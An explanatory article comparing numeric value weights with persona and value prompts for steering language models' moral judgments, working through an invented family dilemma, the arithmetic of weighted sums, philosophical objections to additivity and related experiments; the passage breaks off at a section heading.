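# Numeric value weights compared with persona and value prompts for steering language models' moral judgments

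## Two ways to give a language model someone's values

By default, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) makes moral judgments using the priorities it learned in training, which the user may not share. Steering makes the model judge from a chosen set of values instead. There are two main ways to do this. One is to have the model score each moral consideration separately, then combine the scores outside the model using weights the user can adjust. The other is to tell the model in words whom to answer as or which value to put first. Both can change a model's answers, but it is harder to establish whether the answers change in the way the user intended.

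Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

In an invented case, Ana has found out that her father hides his drinking from his doctor, and she wonders whether to tell the doctor. She believes that adults should run their own lives, so she wants an answer that gives autonomy a lot of weight.

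In the scoring method, the model rates the considerations that bear on an action, and a formula combines those ratings with the user's weights to reach a verdict. Suppose the action is "Ana tells her father's doctor that he hides his drinking", and the considerations are her father's health, honesty, his autonomy and his privacy. For each one, the model returns a number for how relevant it is and another for whether it counts for or against telling. It will probably rate health as highly relevant and in favour, and autonomy as relevant and against. If Ana then raises the weight on autonomy far enough, the verdict changes from "tell" to "don't tell", and she can see which term changed it.

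With the verbal method, Ana writes "prioritize autonomy" or "answer as a libertarian" above her question. The model replies in prose, perhaps advising her to talk to her father first. Because the weighing took place inside the model, Ana cannot tell how much autonomy counted, or whether her instruction also made the model take the health risk less seriously. If she asked for a libertarian, the answer also depends on the model's picture of libertarians, which may be a caricature.

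### How a model scores a consideration

The scoring method comes from *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which is based on value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are many separate values and no single master value underlies them all. On this view, two people can agree on every fact and still decide differently, because the same values matter to them to different degrees.

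To build a model on this idea, they took 31,000 everyday situations that people had typed into an earlier online demo and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, list the values, rights and duties relevant to each. The dataset has 218,000 entries, each labeled by whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could go either way. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three rated 91% of those entries as good. The team then trained a much smaller model, Kaleido, on four fifths of the situations and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

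Kaleido can generate considerations from a short description of an action. Given the description and a consideration, it can also determine whether the consideration is relevant and whether it supports or opposes the action, and write a sentence explaining why. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. The full system generates a hundred candidate considerations, then filters out the irrelevant and repetitive ones, leaving about eight.

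A language model picks its next word by giving every possible word a probability, and Kaleido's scores come from these probabilities. The relevance score is the probability of "relevant" as against "irrelevant". Valence starts out as three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either", which add up to one. Combining them into a single score requires choosing a value for each label. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted "supports" as 1, "either" as 0.5 and "opposes" as 0. Rescaling this to run from −1 to +1 loses no information and lets opposing considerations subtract from the total. On both scales, a middling score can mean that the consideration could either support or oppose, or that the model splits its probability between "supports" and "opposes".

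Relevance seems to be the weaker of the two scores. Kaleido learned it by distinguishing considerations that GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those listed for other situations, so the score predicts whether GPT-4 would have mentioned a consideration. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 human opinions on each of 700 considerations and found that the relevance score had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, with the share of people who called the consideration relevant. Valence did much better, with annotators accepting 92% of the standard version's labels.

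Both scores respond to the details of a case. Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido the sentence "Leticia kisses Marco" and two variants. In the plain version, consent is relevant but could count for or against the kiss. If Marco doesn't agree, consent counts against it. If Marco is sick, health, which normally has little to do with kissing, becomes relevant and counts against it. This was a demonstration on a few sentences, not a measured result, but it shows the scores changing with the case, as the method requires. The score for health should likewise change if Ana's father is about to start a medicine that is dangerous with alcohol, but if a different person asks the same question, only the weights should change.

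To get a verdict, Sorensen and colleagues multiplied each consideration's relevance by its valence and added up the products:

verdict = Σ (relevance × valence)

Here every consideration counts equally once relevance has had its say. They noted that users could give a weight of zero to any value they wanted to leave out. Letting the weight take other values turns that switch into a dial:

verdict = Σ (weight × relevance × valence)

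A full set of such weights is one kind of value profile. A written description of someone's priorities is another.

### Where the weighing happens

Researchers have tried three arrangements: numeric reweighting, prompted weights and verbal prompts. Verbal prompts come in two kinds, which the table lists separately.

| Arrangement | What the user supplies | What does the weighing | In Ana's case |
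|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric reweighting | A weight for each consideration | A formula outside the model | Ana raises the weight on autonomy and the formula recomputes the total |
| Prompted weights | Numbers for priorities, written into the prompt | The model | "Autonomy 0.6, health 0.3, honesty 0.1" |
| Verbal: value prompt | A named value or a ranking of values | The model | "Prioritize autonomy" |
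| Verbal: persona prompt | A description of a person or group | The model, which also has to infer the values | "Answer as a libertarian" |

Prompted weights are the easiest to misread, because they look like numeric reweighting. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used them on moral dilemmas from an online advice forum. They drew up small sets of values, with an importance number for each, based on what the forum's commenters had appealed to, then put these in the prompt and asked the model for a judgment. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) similarly told models how many times worse it is to miss a medical emergency than to send a patient to hospital needlessly. Nothing in either study forced the model to multiply and add.

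Some evidence suggests that models would not simply add up moral considerations on their own. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared ten models' judgments of single acts with their judgments of people described by two acts. Adding up the ratings of the separate acts explained 73% of the variation in the judgments of people. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because an extreme act counted for more than its own rating predicted. The study put no weights in the prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about prompted weights. But if a model does not combine moral facts by adding them, giving it weights will not reproduce the result of a sum. The success or failure of prompted weights is therefore not evidence for or against numeric reweighting.

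Some systems combine the two methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured people's values with a 57-item questionnaire and had a model rate each value's relevance to a question as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then multiplied each relevance rating by the person's score for that value outside the model, much as in numeric reweighting. But they used the products only to pick the two values with the highest products. In their simplest version, they named those two values in the prompt and let the model write its advice. The model still had to weigh the values itself, so as evidence about judgments this version belongs with value prompts.

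Adams and colleagues have a language model score each possible answer on values such as care and authority, and a rule outside the model then picks the answer whose scores are closest to a target. The target specifies a desired level of each value (high on care, low on authority), but not how much each value should count. They left a weighted version to future work.

### What it takes to track a set of values

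A system tracks a set of values faithfully when its verdicts always move in the intended direction and by the intended amount, without unrequested changes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, uses the phrase "Movement Is Not Fidelity" for the point that an answer can change with the instruction and still fall short of this standard.

Steering should at least move a model's answers in the intended direction, but it can fail to do so. If Ana asks for more emphasis on autonomy, for example, the model may become more likely to favour telling the doctor because it interprets "autonomy" as her own freedom to speak. When data on the target group's views is available, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's before and after steering, then subtracting the second distance from the first. A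 positive result means the model moved towards the target, but a model can move away from its default and still score zero or less.

The amount matters because most people do not want one value to win every time. If Ana asks for slightly more weight on autonomy and the model lets autonomy override everything else, it has moved in the right direction but too far, and its answer is still wrong. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) defines steerability as requiring a model to express a value at a specified strength. Models can also move too little. Yamin and colleagues asked models to apply particular cost ratios, then compared these with the ratios that best explained each model's decisions. Two Claude models consistently moved in the right direction, but over a narrower range than requested.

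A side effect is a change in judgment on something the instruction was not meant to affect. Ana's request might make the model care less about honesty, or change its answer to her next question, about a loan to her brother. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates side effects from errors in the amount of change. It treats the request as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each property of the output. Error along the arrow is miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change), and movement at right angles to it is a side effect. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models tested, the median share of movement at right angles was still about 0.72. But the task was rewriting texts to be more formal or harder to read, and the models are now old, so the method carries over to moral judgment better than the number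 does.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked directly for side effects on other values. Human readers rated how strongly pieces of advice expressed various values on a six-point scale. Naming two values in the prompt raised the ratings for those two by 0.19 points and left the others unchanged. This is reassuring, but the intended shift was also small, and the readers were rating the tone of advice rather than a verdict.

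The last requirement is stability. If a model advises Ana to keep quiet when prompted to "prioritize autonomy" but to call the doctor when prompted to "respect personal freedom," she can't rely on either answer. Scores can be unstable too. Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly texts expressed a value, from −10 to +10. The sign flipped between models at a rate of 48%, and rewording the request moved ratings by 3.6 points on average. Having models rank texts against each other reduced the flip rate to 29%. Numeric reweighting adds up the scores the same way every time, but the scores are still only as stable as the model that produced them.

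### Obeying, imitating and judging well

All this assumes that the steering has a clear goal, but studies often conflate three: following a stated change in values, reproducing the judgments of a real group, and judging well.

The field's terminology makes it easy to confuse steering a model toward abstract values with steering it toward the views of actual populations. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines steerable pluralism as a model's ability to take on a given value, framework or group perspective and answer in a way that faithfully reflects it. This definition covers both kinds of steering, but a model can have the ability for one and lack it for the other. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests both under the same name. In one task the model identifies whether a stated moral perspective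 supports an action, and in another it predicts the most common answer in a demographic group.

These tasks need different evidence. We can check whether a model obeyed "prioritize autonomy" by looking at the instruction and at what autonomy implies in the case. To check whether it answered as conservatives would, we need to know what conservatives say when asked, which reasoning about conservatism can't establish. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want the advice to express the user's priorities, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to predict what users would choose. Russo and colleagues instead count a method as successful when the share of model answers calling an action acceptable comes close to the share of forum commenters who said so, regardless of whether the commenters were right. Their prompted weights narrowed the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8.

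How well a model judges is harder to test than how closely it follows a user's values, and the two can conflict. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, the method that matched users' values best combined a prompt with extra training. An automatic judge rated the logic of its advice 3.41 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the unsteered model. The drop was smaller with human raters, from 4.10 to 3.88, so part of the automatic judge's penalty may have come from a bias against the values themselves.

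The triage study comes closest to testing good judgment, because doctors had already decided which patients needed emergency care. This let Yamin and colleagues measure separately how well a model recognised emergencies and how closely it followed the requested trade-off between errors. A model could follow the trade-off exactly and still send the wrong patients home if it estimated risk poorly. No panel of doctors has decided the right answer to Ana's question, so experiments on moral cases like hers can show whether a model followed instructions or matched the views of some group of people, but they show much less about whether she should make the call.

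## What changing a weight does to a verdict

In numeric reweighting, the verdict is the sign of the weighted sum:

verdict = sign of Σ (weight × relevance × valence)

Relevance ranges from 0 to 1 and valence from −1 to +1. A positive total is a verdict for the action, a negative total is a verdict against it, and a total of zero gives no verdict.

In Ana's case the action is still telling her father's doctor about the drinking. Suppose the model scores her father's well-being, honesty, his autonomy and Ana's loyalty to him, and returns these invented numbers:

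| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Contribution at weight 1 | Weight at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 | below 0.89 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.30 | below 0.70 |
| Autonomy | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 | above 1.125 |
| Loyalty | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 | above 1.30 |

With every weight at 1, the total is +0.09, so the verdict is to tell the doctor, but only just. The last column assumes that Ana changes one weight and leaves the others at 1. Without autonomy, the contributions add up to +0.81, so the total is 0.81 − 0.72 × (autonomy's weight), which reaches zero at a weight of 1.125. If Ana gives autonomy a weight of 2, the total is −0.63 and the verdict is not to tell.

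A change in a score can also flip the verdict. If the model lowers well-being's valence from 0.9 to 0.75, perhaps because Ana worded her question differently, the total falls to −0.045, even though her values haven't changed. A small change like this can flip the verdict only when the total is close to zero. With autonomy at a weight of 2, the total would be −0.44 even if well-being had the highest possible scores.

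### What the rule guarantees

If Ana raises a weight by d and the scores stay fixed, the total changes by d × relevance × valence. Relevance is never negative, so any change has the same sign as the valence. More weight on autonomy therefore moves the total towards "don't tell", or leaves it unchanged if autonomy has a score of zero. Here, each extra 0.1 of weight on autonomy moves the total by 0.072, whatever the starting weight, while honesty still contributes +0.30. The same weights and scores always give the same verdict.

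This covers most of what faithful tracking requires, and it follows from the arithmetic alone. Nobody has a similar derivation for a verbal prompt such as "prioritize autonomy", so researchers have to measure its effect.

Raising a weight is guaranteed to push the verdict in the right direction only if the valence score is right. If the model misreads "autonomy" as Ana's own and scores it +0.8, raising the weight will always push the verdict towards telling. The verdict also changes in jumps, even though the total changes smoothly. Raising the autonomy weight from 1 to 1.1 changes nothing that Ana can see, but raising it from 1.1 to 1.15 reverses the advice.

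The verdict depends only on the ratios between weights. Weights of 1, 1, 2 and 1 give the same verdict as 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number without changing its sign. The raw total is therefore a poor measure of how clear the verdict is. A better measure is the total divided by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which is 4% for Ana's case with equal weights and 22% with autonomy at 2.

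The model also has to produce the scores without access to the weights. If it rescores the case after being told that Ana cares about autonomy, it may shift the other scores too, and then the guarantee no longer holds. A saved weight also applies to every later question, which causes side effects if Ana meant it only for her father.

### Scales and overlapping considerations

We can interpret a weight of 2 only if we know the range covered by the scores it multiplies. In decision analysis, the study of choices between options with competing aims, weights are scaling constants that convert units of one score into units of another. Suppose someone choosing a flat scores rent from 0 (the most expensive flat) to 1 (the cheapest). If the rents run from €900 to €1,000, the scale covers a difference of €100. If they run from €900 to €2,000, it covers €1,100, so rent should get a larger weight even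 though the person cares about money just as much.

People do not make this adjustment when they rate importance directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of outcomes. A slider labelled "How important is autonomy to you?" could lead people to make the same mistake. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another. For Ana, the question would be how serious the risk to her father's health must be before she would override his wishes. Her answer would fix the ratio between two weights, and the formula needs only that ratio.

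The choice of scale affects the verdict even when the weights stay the same. *Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making* makes this point about the weighted averages that environmental planners use to rank options. In Ana's case, suppose one model gives autonomy a valence of −0.8 and a more cautious model gives it −0.4. A weight of 2 with the cautious model has the same effect as a weight of 1 with the other, so the verdict goes back to telling the doctor. A value profile tuned on one scoring model may therefore not work with another.

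The effect of changing a weight also depends on where zero falls on the valence scale. If valence ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, autonomy's −0.8 would become 0.1 and its contribution would be +0.09. Raising autonomy's weight would then push the total up, towards telling, even though autonomy opposes telling.

A subtler problem is that the scores measure confidence, not how much is at stake. Sorensen and colleagues took their model's scores from probabilities, so a valence near +1 means the model is confident that a consideration supports the action. Telling the doctor clearly supports well-being whether the drinking would cause a mild headache or a fatal reaction with a new medicine, so the two cases could get nearly the same valence. Relevance may reflect some of the difference, but the model wasn't trained to rate degrees of seriousness. In decision analysis, weights work as intended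 only if the scores record how good or bad an outcome is on each attribute.

The total also depends on how finely someone divides up the considerations. Suppose the model adds privacy to Ana's list, with a relevance of 0.7 and a valence of −0.6. This contributes −0.42, which takes the total from +0.09 to −0.33 and flips the verdict. If privacy is a separate concern here, the flip is right. But if privacy and a consideration already on the list both express the objection that her father should decide who knows about his drinking, the formula has counted one concern twice. Splitting a single weight equally between them brings the total back up to +0.24.

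This happens in practice. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Sorensen and colleagues' system listed six considerations against the action: safety, the right to safety, the right to life and physical integrity, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. The first three are about safety and the last three are about obeying the law. Efficiency was the only consideration in favour, so with equal weights, safety and obeying the law would each count three times and efficiency once. The system filters out repetitive items by text similarity, so the same concern can still get through in different words.

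### Prohibitions and rankings

Some people believe that certain acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. A weighted sum can't represent this belief, because enough considerations on the other side will outweigh any finite weight.

Suppose Ana believes she must never betray her father's confidence, and gives loyalty a weight of 10. In the original case the total drops to −2.61, as she would want. But in another case the model might give loyalty a relevance of only 0.05. Loyalty would then contribute just −0.25, which well-being could easily outweigh. A weight of 1,000 would prevent that, but it would also let very slight disloyalty decide the verdict. Even with a relevance of 0.01 and a valence of −0.3, loyalty would contribute −3, which well-being and honesty together couldn't offset at full strength.

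Strict rankings raise the same difficulty. In a lexical ordering, the first value decides, and the second counts only if the first is tied. Philosophers disagree about whether morality contains such orderings. Some think moral principles can be ranked by importance, while others leave the balance to unaided judgment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*). Verbal prompts can express a lexical ordering more easily than weights can, with an instruction like "honesty first, then loyalty", whether or not the model follows it. A scoring system would need a separate step that checks for prohibited actions, or compares the values in order, before it adds up the scores. That step needs a cut-off for when a prohibition applies, and errors in scores near the cut-off will matter a great deal.

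### Whether moral considerations add up

The problems so far concern how to set up the sum, but a deeper objection is that morality may not work by addition at all. *The additive fallacy* (1988), by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, makes this case and criticizes an argument by James Rachels about two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones arrives intending to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

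The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Kagan's reply, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Rachels draws a general conclusion about killing from one pair of cases.
2. This works only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ in that factor alone.
3. That is true only if each factor adds its own separate amount to a total. Kagan calls this the Additive Assumption.
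4. But one can describe another pair, matched just as carefully, in which killing seems far worse than letting die.
5. If Rachels's method were sound, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. So the method is unsound, and there is reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

Kagan also asked why the function should be addition and not, say, multiplication.

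The argument depends on the intuition that Smith and Jones are equally bad, which some philosophers reject. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. If she is right, killing makes a difference in Rachels's pair too, and the two pairs no longer conflict. Warren Quinn argued that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, even though an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. Ana is asking whether to act, so if Quinn is right, intuitions about how much to blame Smith and Jones are weak evidence about questions like hers. However, Kamm holds that a property's effect can change with context, and she does not defend addition.

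Numeric reweighting is predictable because each contribution stays the same whatever happens to the others. Kagan doubts that morality has this property. Suppose years of drinking have damaged Ana's father's judgment. It seems more natural to say that his autonomy now counts for less than to add his impaired judgment to the sum as another consideration in favour of telling, with its own fixed contribution. If his judgment is half impaired, autonomy's contribution should shrink from −0.72 to −0.36, which raises the total with equal weights to +0.45.

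There are two ways to build this in. One is an interaction term, an extra part of the formula that multiplies autonomy's contribution by how sound his judgment is. Someone has to think of each interaction beforehand, and the number of possible pairs grows from 6 with four considerations to 28 with eight. The other is to let the model lower autonomy's relevance from 0.9 to 0.45 when it reads about his condition. This needs no new formula and can handle interactions that nobody listed. But the model then makes the hard moral judgment when it sets the relevance score, and Ana can't adjust that score.

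Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives a more ambitious defence, arguing that additivity can fit a view of Kant's on which happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Adding the value of virtue to the value of happiness seems unable to capture this view. Brown replies that the two overlap, so simple addition counts their common part twice. Applied literally, simple addition would give any fact combined with itself twice its own value, which is possible only if everything has a value of zero. Kant's view fits if one adds only parts that do not overlap. Brown therefore suggests renaming Kagan's "Additive Fallacy" the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

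The defence is of little use for reweighting. Brown adds up parts that are propositions like "she is either vicious or happy". He can accept this because he thinks only the values of complete situations matter in such cases. But Ana has to set weights on the parts, and she has no idea how much she cares about a proposition like that.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling proves that no weights can reproduce certain patterns of judgment. One of his examples, borrowed from John Horty, is about going for a run. Heat is a reason not to go, and so is rain, but the two together are not so bad. Suppose you should run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, but not if it is only one. Score each factor +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Heat without rain must give a negative total, so heat's weight minus rain's weight must be below zero. Rain without heat must also give a negative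 total, so rain's weight minus heat's weight must be below zero. These two differences add up to zero, so they cannot both be negative.

Keeling grants that cases of this kind have a fairly good answer. The weather matters because of how unpleasant it makes the run, so the right consideration is comfort, which can go into a sum. A scoring model already works like this when it reads a whole situation and scores values instead of raw facts.

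Keeling thinks cases that need two considerations together are harder to explain away. Suppose a witness should affirm that she saw a defendant plotting against the state only if doing so would be both honest and just. With scores of +1 and −1, an honest but unjust statement gets a total equal to honesty's weight minus justice's, and a just but dishonest one gets the reverse. The rule should approve neither statement, so neither total can be positive, which means the weights must be exactly equal. If a user puts more weight on honesty, the rule approves honest but unjust statements. Requiring a higher total for approval would fix this case but give wrong verdicts in others where one consideration is enough. For example, either kindness or a promise may be sufficient reason to give money to a homeless person. Keeling shows that no single threshold handles both kinds of case.

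Holism about reasons is a related view, associated mainly with Jonathan Dancy. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) separates two of Dancy's claims. The first is that a reason for an action in one case can be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. The fact that you lent me a book is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but not if you stole it. The second is that reasons do not always combine by simple addition.

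Only Dancy's claim about addition conflicts with the weighted sum, because the scores are already meant to change with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is a reason to make the remark if the audience will appreciate it, a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre, and perhaps no reason if the remark is offensive.

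Dancy and other particularists go further and conclude from holism that morality has no exceptionless principles. Their opponents reply that the effects of context may themselves follow rules. On one reading of Kant, for example, someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when it is consistent with the moral law. This rule is general, even though it makes the value of happiness depend on context. Another reply includes the context in the reason itself, as in "a funny, inoffensive remark to a receptive audience". But such detailed reasons seldom come up twice, so a user could hardly set a weight for each of them, and would learn little about her next case from doing so.

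Berker objects that Dancy's two claims together leave the word "reason" without a clear meaning. He compares reasons to gravity. If the force between two bodies changed unpredictably with every other body around, and no formula gave the combined effect, it would be unclear what the force of one body on another was. Likewise, a user can understand what "more weight on autonomy" means only if autonomy contributes to verdicts in some regular way. Scores can still vary a good deal from case to case, as long as the rule for combining them stays the same.

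How much this matters depends on what the user wants. If Ana wants her stated weights applied, adding the weighted scores does that by definition. If she wants the verdict she would reach after careful thought, the additive rule is a guess about how she thinks, and Kagan and Keeling give reasons to expect it to fail in some cases. The guess is probably reasonable when the considerations are few and distinct and the model has scored them in context. It is least reliable for prohibitions and for values that count only in combination.

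### When the weights are only partly known

The verdict depends on whether autonomy has a weight of 1.1 or 1.2, but Ana is unlikely to know which it should be. A system can instead accept a range of permitted weights and give a verdict only if it is the same for every permitted weighting. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule for language models that compare two answers on several criteria, and the rule applies directly to a choice between telling and not telling. The system computes the lowest and highest totals possible with the permitted weights. The verdict is to tell if the lowest total is above zero and not to tell if the highest is below zero. Otherwise, the system gives no verdict.

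| What Ana allows | Lowest total | Highest total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy from 1 to 2, the others at 1 | −0.63 | +0.09 | None |
| Autonomy from 1.2 to 2, the others at 1 | −0.63 | −0.05 | Don't tell |
| Each weight from 0.2 to 0.4, adding up to 1 | −0.13 | +0.18 | None |
| Autonomy at 2, the others anywhere from 0 to 1 | −1.74 | −0.33 | Don't tell |

The last row shows that Ana can reach a verdict even if she is sure only that autonomy counts at least twice as much as anything else on the list.

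Pan and colleagues prove that narrowing the set of permitted weightings can add verdicts but never reverse one. They also prove that any other rule that never goes against a permitted weighting reaches the same verdicts or fewer. Equal weights are a substantive choice like any other, so a system that defaults to them when the user gives no weights has chosen some of her values for her. Pan and colleagues found that language models acting as judges often do something similar, picking a winner when the stated criteria do not determine one.

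The bounds can differ between criteria. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples with four criteria, each weight must be at least 0.10, safety's weight can be as high as 0.55, and the others can be no higher than 0.40. If safety favours one answer and the other three criteria favour another, the result depends on which permitted weights are used, so the rule withholds a verdict. If the one opposing criterion is not safety, the answer favoured by the other three wins under every permitted weighting. This protects safety without making it a veto, which Pan and colleagues say would need a separate rule, as would strict rankings and interactions between criteria.

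People who can't state bounds on their weights can make choices instead. Each time Ana says which of two pieces of advice she prefers, she rules out the weights that would have favoured the other. Pan and colleagues tried this on 80 people who had rated pairs of chatbot answers, using up to four choices from each. Some set of weights fitted all the choices for 78 of them, but a weighted sum could not describe even those few preferences for the other two. The method settled 110 comparisons that had been open before, but these verdicts were much less reliable than those that needed no trade-off. Where the person had a clear preference, the newly settled verdicts contradicted it in 15% of cases, compared with 0.7% where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on some.

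Leaving the weights imprecise does not answer the objections to addition either. Keeling considers a version of the sum that has imprecise weights and again requires every weighting to agree. This version can handle cases where two considerations are needed together, but not cases where either one is enough.

### Weights and target levels

Some systems, such as Adams and colleagues', use a target level instead of a weight. A weight sets how much a value counts in the verdict, while a target sets how much of the value an answer should show. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as a number next to the name of a value.

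Suppose there are two possible replies to Ana. The first says only that it's her father's decision, and a model rates it 1.0 for respecting autonomy and 0.2 for protecting well-being. The second suggests that she talk to him and offer to come along to the doctor, and the model rates it 0.7 for both. With a weight of 2 on autonomy and 1 on well-being, the first reply wins by 2.2 to 2.1. With targets of 0.7 for autonomy and 0.6 for well-being, the second wins easily, because the first is too high on autonomy and too low on well-being.

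Under a weighted sum, more of a positively weighted value always improves an answer's total, whereas exceeding a target level counts as an error. The difference is largest at zero, where a weight of zero on authority makes the system ignore authority, while a target of zero makes it favor answers that show no respect for authority. A system can use both, with the target setting the desired level of each value and the weight setting how much missing that level matters. But someone who wants autonomy to count for more when values conflict needs a higher weight, because raising the target may give her advice that talks more about autonomy without changing what it recommends.

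## Experiments that run scoring and prompting on the same questions

When researchers have tested scoring and prompting on the same moral questions, scoring has usually matched the requested values somewhat more often. In the closest direct comparison, by Adams and colleagues, the gap on moral questions was only three to four percentage points. They tested target levels rather than weights, so their result is only indirect evidence of what happens when a user changes a weight.

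### The same target in numbers and in words

The moral questions came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions people posted on Reddit, paired with chatbot replies. One question is whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or to burn all your bridges. One reply is to try to stay friends, and another is to burn the bridges.

The model had to choose the reply that best fitted a target. Each target gave a number from 0 to 1 for one or more of six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the "moral foundations" in a psychological theory of moral judgment.

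In the scoring method, the model rated all the replies to a question from 0 to 100 on one value at a time, giving a sentence of reasoning before each rating. The prompt defined the value and included five similar questions with the ratings filled in. A formula outside the model then selected the reply whose ratings had the smallest Euclidean distance from the target. In the prompting method, the model received the target in words, such as "Strongly demonstrates care", and chose a reply itself. Adams and colleagues also tried the distance formula with Kaleido's valence scores.

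The first test used 336 moral questions and 60 randomly chosen targets, ten for each number of values from one to six. A second test used 500 questions from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives the share of correct choices when each method combined five runs of the model. Random guessing would get about half right.

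| Questions | Model | Prompting | Scoring | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% | 3.0 |
| Moral | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% | 4.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% | 7.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% | 11.2 |

Scoring outperformed prompting in all four comparisons, but neither method did much better than guessing on the moral questions. Both models date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. The published margins of about five points measure how accuracy varied between targets, not how much the gap between the methods would change with different questions.

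Prompting did particularly poorly on low targets, which ask for replies that lack every value on the list. Even without a target, the models tended to pick replies that showed more of each value, and asking for the opposite did not fully correct this. Scoring did about equally well on high and low targets, probably because the model only rated the replies and did not choose between them.

Prompting also got worse as targets included more values. It did no better than guessing with all five HelpSteer2 qualities in the target, and its accuracy fell significantly with all six moral values, while scoring stayed above chance throughout.

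The scoring prompts, unlike the verbal prompts, contained worked examples, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers gave the prompted models five similar questions with the correct reply marked. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points in one of four comparisons and fell by up to 2.6 points in the others. Removing the examples from the scoring method lowered its accuracy by at most 1.9 points, so the examples probably account for little of the gap.

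Kaleido barely beat guessing, no matter how many values the target included. So moving the choice outside the model doesn't help much if the scores are poor.

Scoring was also slow, taking 221 seconds per moral question with the smaller Llama model, compared with 11 for prompting. But the scores don't depend on the target, so the formula can reuse them for any of the 117,649 possible targets in the moral test. Ana could try several settings on one question and wait only once. A prompted model has to answer again for each target, which is why the comparison used only 60 targets.

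### What counted as a correct reply

A reply counted as correct if its human labels were closest to the target under the same distance formula that the scoring method uses, so scoring with perfect ratings would get every question right. The prompted model had to trade the values off against one another without access to the formula.

Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. Reply A is labeled 1 for care and 0.67 for authority, and reply B is labeled 0.5 and 0.33. Reply B counts as correct because it is closer to the target, at a distance of 0.60 compared with 0.67 for reply A. If the formula added up the gaps instead, reply A would count as correct, because its total would be 0.67 and reply B's would be 0.83. Someone who asked for a caring reply that shows no respect for authority could reasonably prefer either.

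This problem can arise only when a target contains several values, because with one value both formulas pick the same reply. Prompting did worst on targets with several values, so some of its decline may come from a mismatch with the formula rather than from a failure to follow instructions.

The moral labels are also rough. Three annotators matched each reply with a rule of thumb, such as being patient with loved ones. They marked which moral values the rule involved and whether the reply agreed with the rule. For each value, an annotator contributed +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 if the value did not come up. Adams and colleagues added the three numbers and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. A care label of 0.67 can mean that one annotator thought of care and the other two didn't. The label measures how many annotators mentioned care, so it is a poor guide to how caring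 the reply is.

This may explain why accuracy was so low. Moving to a model more than twenty times larger raised the scoring method's accuracy by 9.4 points on HelpSteer2 but by only 0.8 points on the moral questions. If the models' ability had been the main limit, the larger one should have done much better on both. A current model might not do much better on the moral test either.

The experiment also did not vary the weights as Ana would. It effectively gave every value in a target a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0. In addition, the models had to choose between replies that express values rather than judge whether an action is right.

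### A stronger form of prompting

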